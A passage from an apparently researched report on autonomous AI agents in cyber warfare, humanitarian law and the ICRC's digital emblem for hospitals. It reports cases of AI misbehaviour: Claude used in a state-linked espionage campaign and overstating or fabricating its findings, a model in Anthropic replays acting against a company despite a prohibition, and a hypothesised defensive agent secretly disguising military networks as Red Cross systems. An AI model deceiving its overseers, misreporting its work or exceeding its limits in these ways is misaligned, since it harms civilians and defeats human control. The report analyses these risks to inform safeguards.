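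Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, also relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform they had expected to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

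The Pentagon had not released its own findings on the strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Days later, a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), cited three sources who said the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review.

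Until the Pentagon publishes them, nobody outside it can judge how much the software contributed. But if the press accounts are right, the military had the correct information for almost seven years and could have spared the school without any AI. The people choosing targets didn't have that information, and some of them assumed the software would catch such errors.

A cyber no-strike list could fail in the same way, and sooner. A hosting company knows when a clinic moves to a new server, but it has no reason to tell a foreign army, and no satellite image would show the move. An agent's operators might also assume the agent checks whether the list is current, while its developers assume the operators do.

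### Harm that spreads from a lawful target

An agent can identify its target correctly and still harm a hospital that depends on that target. Suppose an army's supply officers log in through a commercial identity service, and the agent finds that disabling the service's server would lock them out. The server holds no patient records, so a search of its files would show no sign of a hospital. But the city's hospital uses the same service, so its doctors would be locked out too. To foresee this, the agent would need to know who depends on the server, which the classifiers described above aren't designed to determine.

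Criminal attacks have already caused this kind of harm. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 ransomware attacks on the hospital group Ascension and on Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments and prescriptions for US health care. Hospitals had to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and go back to paper records. A classifier might reasonably label Change Healthcare as a finance or technology company, so an agent that spared only hospitals could still attack it.

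Internet providers pose the same problem on a larger scale. The 2020 Dutch study found that most of the controllers in its results were connected through the country's largest providers. It warned that if one went offline, every organisation connected through it would suffer severely.

Data centres concentrate this risk in single buildings. Three days after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which served customers across the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment. The Intercept (2026) describes them as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. An agent that disabled the software managing a cloud service could cause disruption beyond a single building, affecting customers in several countries at once.

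Lawyers have begun to work out when an attack on a data centre is lawful. A Just Security analysis treats the strikes as part of an international armed conflict between Iran and both Gulf states, so IHL applied. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) regards the strikes as likely war crimes and warns that attacks on data centres may cause civilian harm that goes unseen. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the usual test for dual-use objects to data centres. The hard part of that test is showing that destroying a data centre would offer a definite military advantage.

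UNIDIR adds that attackers must assess this advantage without considering backups that would take over if the data centre failed. That is debatable, because an army that can switch to another data centre within seconds may lose very little. If UNIDIR's reasoning also applied to power supplies, an airbase's power line could be a lawful target even if the base had a week's fuel for its generators.

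Backups also affect how much an attack harms civilians. A hospital with a current copy of its records elsewhere might lose an hour of work, while one without a copy might lose all of them. An attacker has to estimate that harm in the proportionality assessment, but an agent in the data centre may be unable to tell whether a copy exists.

The defending state can identify protected systems much more easily than an attacker can. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. A government could, for instance, keep military workloads out of the data centres that hospitals use, or require hospitals to keep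 working copies of their records elsewhere.

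## Marking protected systems with a digital emblem

An attacker often has to guess which computers belong to a hospital. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would let hospitals mark their own computers in a form that software can read, just as they display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on land. By late 2026 the project had a prototype, but states had not written the emblem into any treaty.

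A digital emblem would help attackers recognise hospitals they want to spare, so an agent with a target restriction could use it well. It would not create new legal protection, as the ICRC has told the UN General Assembly, and it would not block an intruder. It would therefore do little to stop an army that doesn't care what it hits.

### The search for a design

The ICRC started researching a digital emblem in 2020 with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Centre for Cyber Trust, a joint venture of ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. It consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, including former military cyber operators, staff of security companies and specialists in medical IT. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the experts expected the emblem's benefits to outweigh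 its risks.

The experts wanted a sign that would be cheap to install, easy to remove, hard to fake and visible before an attacker breaks in. No single design is likely to meet all these requirements equally well. The table compares the four designs that Rodenhäuser and colleagues assessed.

| Design | How it marks a system | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | A recognisable file or running program on each device | A technician can easily install it | Visitors see it only after they break in, and it is easy to misuse |
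| Domain name | A reserved ending for the system's internet name, such as ".emblem" | People and software can read it from outside, and it covers a whole organisation | A central body has to approve users, and a withdrawn name may keep working for a while |
| Network address | A reserved block of addresses | Routers can see it, so it also marks data in transit | A central body has to assign addresses, and protected and unprotected services may share one |
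| Signed certificate (ADEM) | A digitally signed statement that lists the protected names or addresses | It is hard to forge and needs no central body | Visitors have to decide whose signature to trust |

The file is also unsuitable for many medical devices, because their makers or regulators don't allow hospitals to change the software. A sign that covers a whole network avoids that problem.

The domain-name and network-address designs have the drawback of needing a central body to issue all the names or addresses. That body might be slow or come under political pressure, whereas IHL allows each side in a war, including an armed group, to authorise its own medical services to use the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, therefore want a decentralised system in which no international body approves individual uses. The ICRC settled on the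 Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

### How ADEM works

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft for internet engineers, describes the system, which relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signer made a statement and that nobody has altered it since.

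Suppose a state hospital wants to mark the server that holds its patient records. It first links its public key to its website by putting a fingerprint of the key in the site's security certificate. Public logs record such certificates, so the hospital can't later deny having used the key or show different keys to different visitors.

Next, an authority, such as the health ministry or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the emblems to certain addresses or set a maximum lifetime for them. More than one authority can endorse the same hospital.

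The hospital then signs its own emblem, which names the hospital, lists the protected domain names or network addresses, and gives its start and expiry dates. In Linker's example, the emblem lasts about 31 days. The hospital can send it out through routine internet traffic, such as domain name lookups.

A visitor's software checks the signatures and dates, confirms that the emblem stays within the limits of its endorsements, and compares the hospital's key with the one linked to its website. It also looks for an endorsement from an authority that the visitor already trusts, and finding one gives the strongest result. An emblem signed with an unknown key and carrying no endorsements gives a much weaker result. Linker strongly advises visitors not to accept such an emblem unless they can confirm the key some other way, but keeps the option for emergencies, such as when a field hospital has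 just lost its offices and might have nothing better.

The draft lets visitors choose which authorities to trust. Linker suggests that military units could use the keys of their own state or its allies. But an attacking army will mostly encounter the enemy's hospitals, which the enemy's health ministry will have endorsed. The army would have to accept the enemy's word or look for a second endorsement from someone neutral. According to *Digitales Rotes Kreuz*, a July 2026 report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, who should certify an organisation as humanitarian is one of the questions the test phase has to settle.

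An agent's owner would have to decide before launch how the agent should treat emblems from unfamiliar authorities. A cautious rule would be for the agent to stop and ask a person whenever it finds a correctly signed emblem, even if it doesn't recognize the authority. Following this rule could delay the army or make it miss a lawful target, but would not break the law.

A valid signature shows who made the claim but doesn't establish that it is true. Linker's rules forbid hospitals from marking systems that also serve unprotected purposes, but the checking software can't detect whether a hospital has followed them.

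### Why checking must not reveal the visitor

Military operators examine many networks before they choose a target. If looking for an emblem identified them as likely attackers, they would stop looking. A defender could also use the emblem as bait. *ADEM* (2023), the research paper that introduced the system, therefore requires "covert inspection": visitors must be able to check for an emblem without revealing that they may attack systems that don't have one. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that the painted emblem already works this way, because a hospital can't tell who has seen the red cross on its roof.

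Rodenhäuser and colleagues suggest putting the emblem in information that ordinary visitors routinely request, so that checking for it arouses no suspicion. A neutral third party could instead keep a public list that anyone could consult without contacting the hospital.

Because attackers can check for the emblem secretly, hospitals lose a possible warning that someone is preparing an attack. The emblem's success is also hard to measure, since a hospital can't count the attackers who saw it and left. Rodenhäuser and colleagues accept these drawbacks because the emblem exists to protect medical work, not to help identify attackers.

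### Trials, standards and legal adoption

Work on a standard was already under way in June 2024, when Linker, Basin and colleagues from ETH Zurich, the ICRC and Microsoft submitted a revised draft of *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (2024) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group started in July 2025. It has to define the emblem's uses and requirements, then specify how an emblem attaches to a system and how visitors find it. Linker's January 2026 draft contributes to this work but is not an approved standard, and IETF drafts expire after six months. The ICRC is also working with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose endorsement could give the standard more weight with governments.

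States gave the project cautious support on 31 October 2024, when the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted the resolution *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024) by consensus. The conference brings together the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and the states party to the Geneva Conventions. Rodenhäuser explains in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference* that the resolution encourages the ICRC to keep consulting states about the emblem's purpose and technical feasibility. The resolution doesn't commit any state to adopting or respecting an emblem.

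A few weeks later, the nearly 160 technology companies of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord made their own pledge in *Digital Emblem*. They promise to advocate widespread use of the emblem and to help develop it. They also promise that their products will comply with IHL and that they won't help any government or armed group violate it through cyberattacks on civilians and protected objects. These last two promises could matter more for autonomous agents, because some signatories may supply the software that agents run on. But the pledge sets no deadlines, provides for no outside checks and does not require any product to look for the emblem.

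The ICRC presented the prototype at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, on 9 July 2026. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Microsoft, the Saudi government, and the British and Australian Red Cross among the partners. At the launch, the ICRC's director-general acknowledged that no recognised digital emblem existed yet, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026).

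Several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, and Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that further testing will take several years. ADEM was also tested at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The published accounts of these trials give no results, such as how often attackers noticed the emblem or how many stopped when they did. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* lists what still needs testing under realistic conditions: how organisations deploy the emblem, and how others find, authenticate and verify it. An agent would depend on all of these steps.

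In November, an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the digital emblem project as one of its outstanding cases, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). The award suggests some goodwill in China but is not evidence of how well the technology works.

One of three ways states could bring the emblem into international humanitarian law is to amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers signals such as the flashing blue light on medical aircraft. This is the simpler treaty route, and states last used it in 1993. But the amendment wouldn't bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

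States could instead negotiate a fourth additional protocol, as they did in 2005 with the third, which created the red crystal. A new protocol could attract states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, but it would take longer to negotiate, and each state would have to ratify it. Finally, the two sides in a war could agree to recognise the emblem between themselves. That would be the most flexible option, but they would have to reach agreement while fighting each other.

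An emblem could influence a commander even before any of this happens. Attackers must already do what is feasible to verify their targets, and a commander could hardly justify ignoring a credible signed statement that a server belongs to a hospital.

### Could the emblem do more harm than good?

Some of the ICRC's experts feared that a digital emblem could put the systems it marks at greater risk, mainly because it might lead criminals to hospitals with weak security. An attacker could compile a list of marked systems, or write malware that targets all of them at once. Rodenhäuser and colleagues reply that skilled attackers can already find hospitals, so most of the added danger comes from unskilled ones. A hospital that feels exposed could remove its emblem, although others may have kept a record of the marking.

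Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more fire, but the opposite happened. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a soldier in 1864 had to be near an ambulance to shoot at it, while a criminal can reach a hospital's network from another continent.

Criminals may show some restraint. Speakers at a 2023 meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* (2023) said that the criminal community discourages attacks on "soft targets". In 2020, several ransomware groups told a news site that they had never attacked certain facilities, including hospitals, and would not start. But ransomware attacks disrupted the Ascension hospitals in 2024, so hospitals can't rely on such promises. Hospitals using the emblem would still need ordinary security measures,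 and one risk is that some would neglect those measures.

Armies might also abuse the emblem, for instance by keeping military data on a marked server. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a paper on signs for autonomous warfare, notes that witnesses can photograph a misused red cross on a building, while digital misuse leaves less visible evidence. If nobody can detect or punish abuse, armies have little reason to trust the emblem.

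The ICRC replies that IHL already forbids misuse of the emblem, that treacherous misuse can be a war crime, and that states must suppress abuse under their own laws. ADEM's signed emblems add evidence of who made a false claim and which authority backed that organisation, but someone still has to discover that the claim was false. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) argues that a dishonest administrator could extend an emblem's apparent protection to unprotected devices. It proposes that the device itself generate fresh proof of its status, instead of relying on a fixed emblem that someone could copy.

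A third worry is that attackers will treat every unmarked system as a legitimate target. Legally, protection doesn't depend on the emblem, hospitals are free not to display it, and attackers must verify their targets either way. But developers could easily program an agent to attack any system without an emblem. Such an agent would endanger every hospital that couldn't afford the emblem, hadn't heard of it or had taken it down for safety. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps protect humanitarian organisations online, told Swissinfo that the cost is still unknown and that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt the emblem.

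The emblem also can't make a hostile state obey the law. Participants in the 2023 meeting warned that states might ignore the emblem if nobody could prove who was behind an attack. After the launch, Geneva Solutions wrote that it was not yet clear whether militaries or hackers would respect the emblem.

### Defensive software that imitates protected signs

Software might misuse the emblem without anyone telling it to. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) sets out in full Kwik and Wiese's warning about AI agents that defend military networks. Their argument concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error which actions best achieve a goal.

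Suppose an army trains a defensive cyber agent to minimise successful attacks. The agent might learn from its data that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often than others, or read online that the ICRC has special protection. Defensive agents can often deploy decoys that make a system look like something else. The agent could therefore disguise the army's network as the ICRC's so that law-abiding attackers would leave it alone, possibly without its operators ever knowing.

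Kwik and Wiese reasoned their way to this scenario without training an agent or observing one behave this way, so their analysis can't show how likely the behaviour is. The separate steps are plausible. In British tests in 2026, one AI agent tried to deceive real people without being told to. That is still some way from learning to pose as the Red Cross, but an experiment in a closed network could test the idea directly.

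Kwik and Wiese think an army would break the law if its AI agent disguised itself with a protective emblem, even if nobody intended or foresaw it. Article 38 of Additional Protocol I bans improper use of these emblems, whether or not it deceives anyone. It would probably make no difference if the only victim were another AI agent. Posing as an ordinary civilian company seems lawful if the agent only defends. Lawyers haven't settled which digital features count as a protected sign. A fake website with a red cross is a fairly clear case, but a domain name or network address is less clear.

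Kwik and Wiese suggest training defensive agents with a list of signs, names and addresses that they must never imitate. They also recommend signed emblems such as ADEM, which they think an agent would be extremely unlikely to fake. That seems right as long as the agent has no access to a valid signing key, so an army should keep its medical service's keys away from the software that defends its other networks. ADEM wouldn't prevent cruder imitations, such as a copied web page. An attacking agent that trusted only signed emblems would ignore those imitations, but it would also ignore a real clinic whose only sign was a red cross on its home page.

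### What an emblem would give an autonomous agent

The emblem's main advantage for an agent is that ordinary software can check it. A program outside the AI model could look for an emblem before each new connection and block the connection if it found a valid one, whatever the model had concluded about the target. The agent also wouldn't have to open patient files to learn that a server belongs to a hospital.

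The check for an emblem should not depend on the AI model alone. In Anthropic's replays, a notice forbidding access made the model much less likely to act against the company but did not always stop it. An emblem is a similar notice, so a model that was free to ignore it might sometimes do so.

An emblem would also go out of date less easily than an attacker's no-strike list. If a hospital marks its domain name, the emblem still applies when the hospital's IP address changes. An emblem tied to the old IP address could protect the wrong machine until it expires. Short lifetimes would limit this problem but give hospitals more work. An agent without an internet connection might also not receive notice that an authority had withdrawn an endorsement.

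The benefit depends on how many hospitals take part. In the earlier hypothetical network of 100,000 systems, a classifier missed 50 of the 1,000 protected ones. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 carry valid emblems and the classifier does equally well on marked and unmarked systems. An agent that used both methods would catch all 300 marked systems and 95% of the other 700, so it would miss 35. An agent that looked only for emblems would miss all 700 unmarked systems.

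In that example, the emblem would let officers accept 300 of the flags with little checking and spend their time on the rest. It would not reduce the 1,980 false alarms, because a missing emblem doesn't show that a target is lawful.

Officers would also need to know when the emblem had affected a mission. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* warns that a drone with a limited connection might spare a marked target without its operators finding out, which would leave them unable to investigate misuse of the emblem. A cyber agent could record each emblem it finds and report it when it next has contact with its operators. A person would then have to judge any claim that a marked hospital had lost its protection, because the emblem doesn't show whether it has.

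ADEM would not help with the server that holds both patient records and an army's supply schedules, because the rules forbid the hospital to mark a system that also serves a military purpose. Even if the hospital had a separate machine behind a shared network address, the emblem would cover every service at that address, including those of other customers. The hospital would need its own address, and being able to use the emblem might be a good reason to move to one. If enough hospitals separated their systems to use the emblem, agents would encounter fewer shared servers.

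The emblem is reserved for medical services and certain humanitarian organisations, so most protected objects could not use it. A waterworks or power station generally can't display it, even if a hospital depends on it. An agent that avoided every marked system it found could therefore still cut off a hospital's electricity.

IHL has separate signs for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, for civil defence and for cultural property. D'Cunha and Vignati say the same technology could eventually carry these signs too. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, attended an early meeting on the standard, according to heise online's *DIEM*. A digital sign for dams would be fairly easy to manage, since dams are few and governments know where they are. But IHL has no special sign for waterworks, food stores or ordinary civilian property, so an agent would still have to identify these in some other way.

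## What past cyber operations show about built-in limits

Software can be designed to act only where it recognises its intended target, so that it leaves other systems alone whether or not they carry an emblem marking them as protected. The Stuxnet worm did this, and it is the best-documented case of a target restriction in code. Later operations had weaker limits or none, and some of them disrupted hospitals.

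Stuxnet and the later worms NotPetya and WannaCry were fixed programs, not AI models, so their makers had to set any limits in advance.

### How Stuxnet's limits worked

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. American media later reported, based on leaks, that the United States and Israel had built it together. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, describes four limits built into the worm. It stayed inactive on computers without a particular kind of Siemens industrial software. It did damage only where it found a linked group of 984 centrifuges, the arrangement at Natanz. Each infected computer could pass the worm to no more than three others, and the worm was set to erase itself in 2012.

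Stuxnet's limits on damage worked better than its limit on spreading. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, report that the worm infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide but released its destructive payload only at Natanz. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage.

The first version of Stuxnet went only into the Natanz network. The second went through five companies that worked for the plant, and it also reached those companies' other customers. Each copy could infect at most three new computers, but this could not prevent the spread because there was no limit on the total. If every copy had infected three, the tenth round alone would have infected about 59,000 computers. The makers also left the stray copies in place, although Kaminska and colleagues think the makers could probably have deleted them.

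In effect, Stuxnet carried a list of approved targets with one entry, which described equipment instead of an address. Such an entry stays valid when an address changes, but it works only if the target is distinctive and the attacker knows it in detail. Stuxnet's makers had studied the Natanz systems closely beforehand. A rented server that holds supply schedules has no such distinctive equipment. Natanz was also an easier case because no city depended on its centrifuges.

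### Stuxnet's legality and its score for human control

Experts disagree about whether international humanitarian law applied to Stuxnet. Based on public information, some legal scholars think that if it did, the worm probably complied with the rules of distinction and proportionality. This assumes that the centrifuges were a military objective. The code could confirm that it had found the centrifuges, but people had to decide whether attacking them was lawful.

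Singer describes a related ethical dispute over Stuxnet. Critics call it indiscriminate because it entered thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Its defenders reply that it harmed none of those computers and killed nobody, whereas Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear site killed eleven people. The law mostly supports the defenders on this point, because proportionality depends on the expected harm, not on how many computers the software enters. But the owners of those computers still had to remove Stuxnet, and at first they couldn't know that it was harmless to them.

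Nayak and colleagues give Stuxnet only 0.44 out of 1 on their scale of human control. It gets 0.60 for how well its makers understood it but 0.29 for their ability to stop it. This doesn't contradict the legal view, which concerns what Stuxnet damaged, because a worm can spare civilians even if nobody can stop it.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to parts of US critical infrastructure for at least five years, scored highest in the sample, at 0.66. By this measure, its operators had more control than Stuxnet's makers did, yet they were inside systems that civilians depend on.

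The 0.44 is also uncertain. When public reports don't cover one of the ratings, Nayak and colleagues assign a low value, so a secret off switch would count as no off switch. The copies of a language model they used as a check scored every past operation even lower, with none above 0.37. But Stuxnet's total would pass under their formula if the chance that its target was civilian were below about 23%, though Stuxnet would still fail their separate test of whether anyone could stop it.

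### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, as Lawfare recounts, destructive software called NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies, then spread around the world. It looked like ransomware, but its damage was irreversible. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. The shipping company Maersk reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

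One victim was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), Heritage Valley lost the computer systems for cardiology, radiology, surgery and other critical work for about a week. Staff could not see patients' histories or laboratory records. Administrative systems were down for almost a month.

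Kaminska and colleagues found no limit on targets in NotPetya. It entered through accounting software that organisations across Ukraine used to file taxes, and it could not tell one organisation from another before it did its damage. The attackers also collected the official registration numbers of the software's users. Kaminska and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers wanted to reach many organisations. A limit was probably feasible, because the attackers could have used those numbers to confine the damage to chosen organisations, at least at the point of entry.

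The US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and they are presumed innocent unless convicted. No public evidence shows that the attackers meant to harm hospitals in Pennsylvania. But in an armed conflict, an attack can be unlawful even if nobody meant to hit a hospital. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

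Kaminska and colleagues think IHL did not cover NotPetya because the operation fell below the threshold of a use of force. This is debatable, since they acknowledge that it began as part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and IHL governs operations in an existing conflict whether or not each one would count as a use of force by itself. It is harder to say whether destroying data without physical damage was an "attack". Britain condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design", but by 2021 no state had formally said that the operation broke international law.

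Kaminska and colleagues propose a non-binding norm that would also apply in peacetime: states should design cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage. States would review each design before launch. Stuxnet would meet this norm, but NotPetya would not.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that Britain and the United States attributed to North Korea, had struck six weeks earlier. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations, and five emergency departments had to divert some patients.

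The attackers did not specifically target the NHS, and their motive was apparently money, but WannaCry had no limit that would have spared a hospital. A security researcher activated its kill switch on the first evening, and after that the worm stopped locking computers. Nayak and colleagues describe the switch as an accidental leftover from debugging. Even a deliberate switch of this kind would stop the software everywhere at once, not just in hospitals, and only after someone had noticed the harm.

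The worm locked 34 of the 80 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported other disruption. Some had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution and had to work with pen and paper. A target restriction would have done little for them if they had still heard about the worm. If an army's agent spreads widely, hospitals may disconnect their systems because they have no way of knowing that the agent would not harm them.

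WannaCry took place outside any armed conflict, so it was a matter for criminal law and the peacetime rules between states.

### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) blames Russia and names Ukraine's military as the probable main target. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also affected wind farms in central Europe.

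The damage stayed within one consumer part of the network and did not reach the government customers that Viasat managed directly. The attackers may have chosen that boundary, or they may have had no access beyond it. It would have been an odd target restriction, because it spared government users and hit households.

Denmark, the EU and close allies assess that Russia knew about the attack's effects beyond Ukraine, according to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*. Russia may still not have been aiming at foreign households. Neither Viasat nor the British government mentions harm to hospitals.

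Whether this was an "attack" may depend on the state of the modems. According to the British statement, Viasat said that tens of thousands of terminals were beyond repair. According to Viasat's own overview, a factory reset could fully restore them, although the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online. The operation was an attack even on one of the narrower readings if owners had to replace equipment, but only on a wider reading, such as France's, if a reset was enough.

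### AI-run operations in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group it described as Chinese state-sponsored was using its Claude model in an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

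This was espionage outside an armed conflict, so IHL did not apply. The group copied information without disabling anything. Even in wartime, copying data is not normally an attack, although the special protection of medical services may still restrict it.

People, not software, limited the targets by choosing the organisations and approving the main steps, such as the move from exploration to intrusion and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. An army could check for protected targets at similar points. But a reviewer with ten minutes would have to rely on the agent's own summary, and Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

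Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not prevent the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity was sustained, and then banned the accounts. An army running its own model would have no outside supplier monitoring its use.

Later cases also involved stealing information rather than disabling services. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a month-long data theft from Mexican government agencies, beginning in December 2025, in which the attackers used Claude. In 2026, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it suspected China-linked groups had carried out. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had searched government systems, stolen data and moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

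In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that the victims appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a state or group behind the attack. In a war, the law would normally protect such websites, but Otto mentions no limit in the system that would have spared them.

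### Cyber operations in current wars

In one documented case, NotPetya, a cyber operation in Russia's war against Ukraine, disabled hospitals in the United States, which was not a party to the conflict.

The same conflict includes operations against electricity supplies. The US indictment alleges that the Russian unit behind NotPetya also caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The 2016 blackout, in Kyiv, lasted an hour, according to Nayak and colleagues. In 2022, defenders stopped a later version of the software used in that attack before it could do damage. Because power grids are often dual-use objects, these operations alone don't show that the attackers ignored a legal limit.

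Cyber operations also supported US military action in Iran and Venezuela, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The article does not make clear whether AI agents took part. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already targeting critical infrastructure and the UN's humanitarian operations. However, "AI-enabled" could describe attacks in which people made every decision.

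As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of an autonomous agent built on an AI model carrying out a cyber operation in an armed conflict. Under broader definitions of autonomous agents that include fixed programs, NotPetya would qualify.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no army has used an AI agent this way. Just Security notes reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations with the company's help. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Either project could have reached real use without being announced.

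If armies use such agents, they could reach far more systems. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. Agents would ease the shortage of skilled people. If a restriction failed to protect 5% of hospitals, the agents would then harm more hospitals because they would encounter more.

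### Why successful restrictions stay out of sight

Past operations are a poor sample for judging how often restrictions work. The public usually learns about an operation because it failed, spread or leaked. If an agent reaches a hospital's server, recognises it and leaves, the hospital has no damage to report and may never know the agent was there.

Suppose, for example, that 100 operations each reach one hospital, and that a restriction works in 95 of them. The other five harm the hospital, and four of those become public. Outsiders would see four failures and no successes, although the true failure rate was 5%. They could also mistake an unrestricted agent's clean record for the result of careful design, when the agent had never encountered a hospital.

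Researchers could study Stuxnet's code partly because one of its limits failed and copies spread beyond Natanz. If the worm had stayed there, outsiders might never have learned about its expiry date or its checks for particular equipment. Kaminska and colleagues are right that captured software can reveal whether its makers tried to limit the harm. It will be harder to find this out about an AI agent if the model and its restrictions run on the owner's computers, because the victim may capture only the tools the agent left behind.

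The main collections of cases are incomplete for similar reasons. Nayak and colleagues scored only operations that governments or major security companies had publicly attributed to a state. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what they do with other models. Switzerland told a UN working group in 2020 that most cyber operations so far had been technically precise and targeted. That suggests restraint is more common than the famous cases imply, but Switzerland could judge only the operations it knew about.

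Armed forces know more about their cyber operations than outsiders do, but they rarely publish it. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, has recalled that in the early 2000s even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified. An army could record every time its software declined a target and later check whether the decision was correct, but no army is known to have published such figures.

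## Why states keep or remove restrictions

Armed forces rarely discuss the limits on their cyber weapons. But in 2026, two American generals spoke publicly about AI agents, and the Pentagon had to explain in a lawsuit why it objected to an AI supplier's limits. These statements show how one powerful state weighs the drawbacks of a restriction.

### What American commanders have said

In April 2026, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, responded to the concern that AI might attack civilian infrastructure by mistake. He said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on", and officers would then test whether the model did what they said it would. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that Novotny sees this as a matter for existing military rules, not new AI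 policies, and that the command would never release a tool without a human in the loop.

Knowing about hospitals in advance seems to mean having a no-strike list. Such a list may omit rented servers. It may also go out of date, as US records on the school in Minab reportedly did. The tests Novotny mentioned could reveal these problems, but Axios reports no results from them.

Army Cyber Command has described its safeguards in more detail. In October, its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference that a task force was training agents in a sandbox and then letting them work in the Army's part of the military network. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed yet. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people check all the agents' work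 for now and that a board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do alone. People therefore remain responsible for accepting risks, as the ICRC would want.

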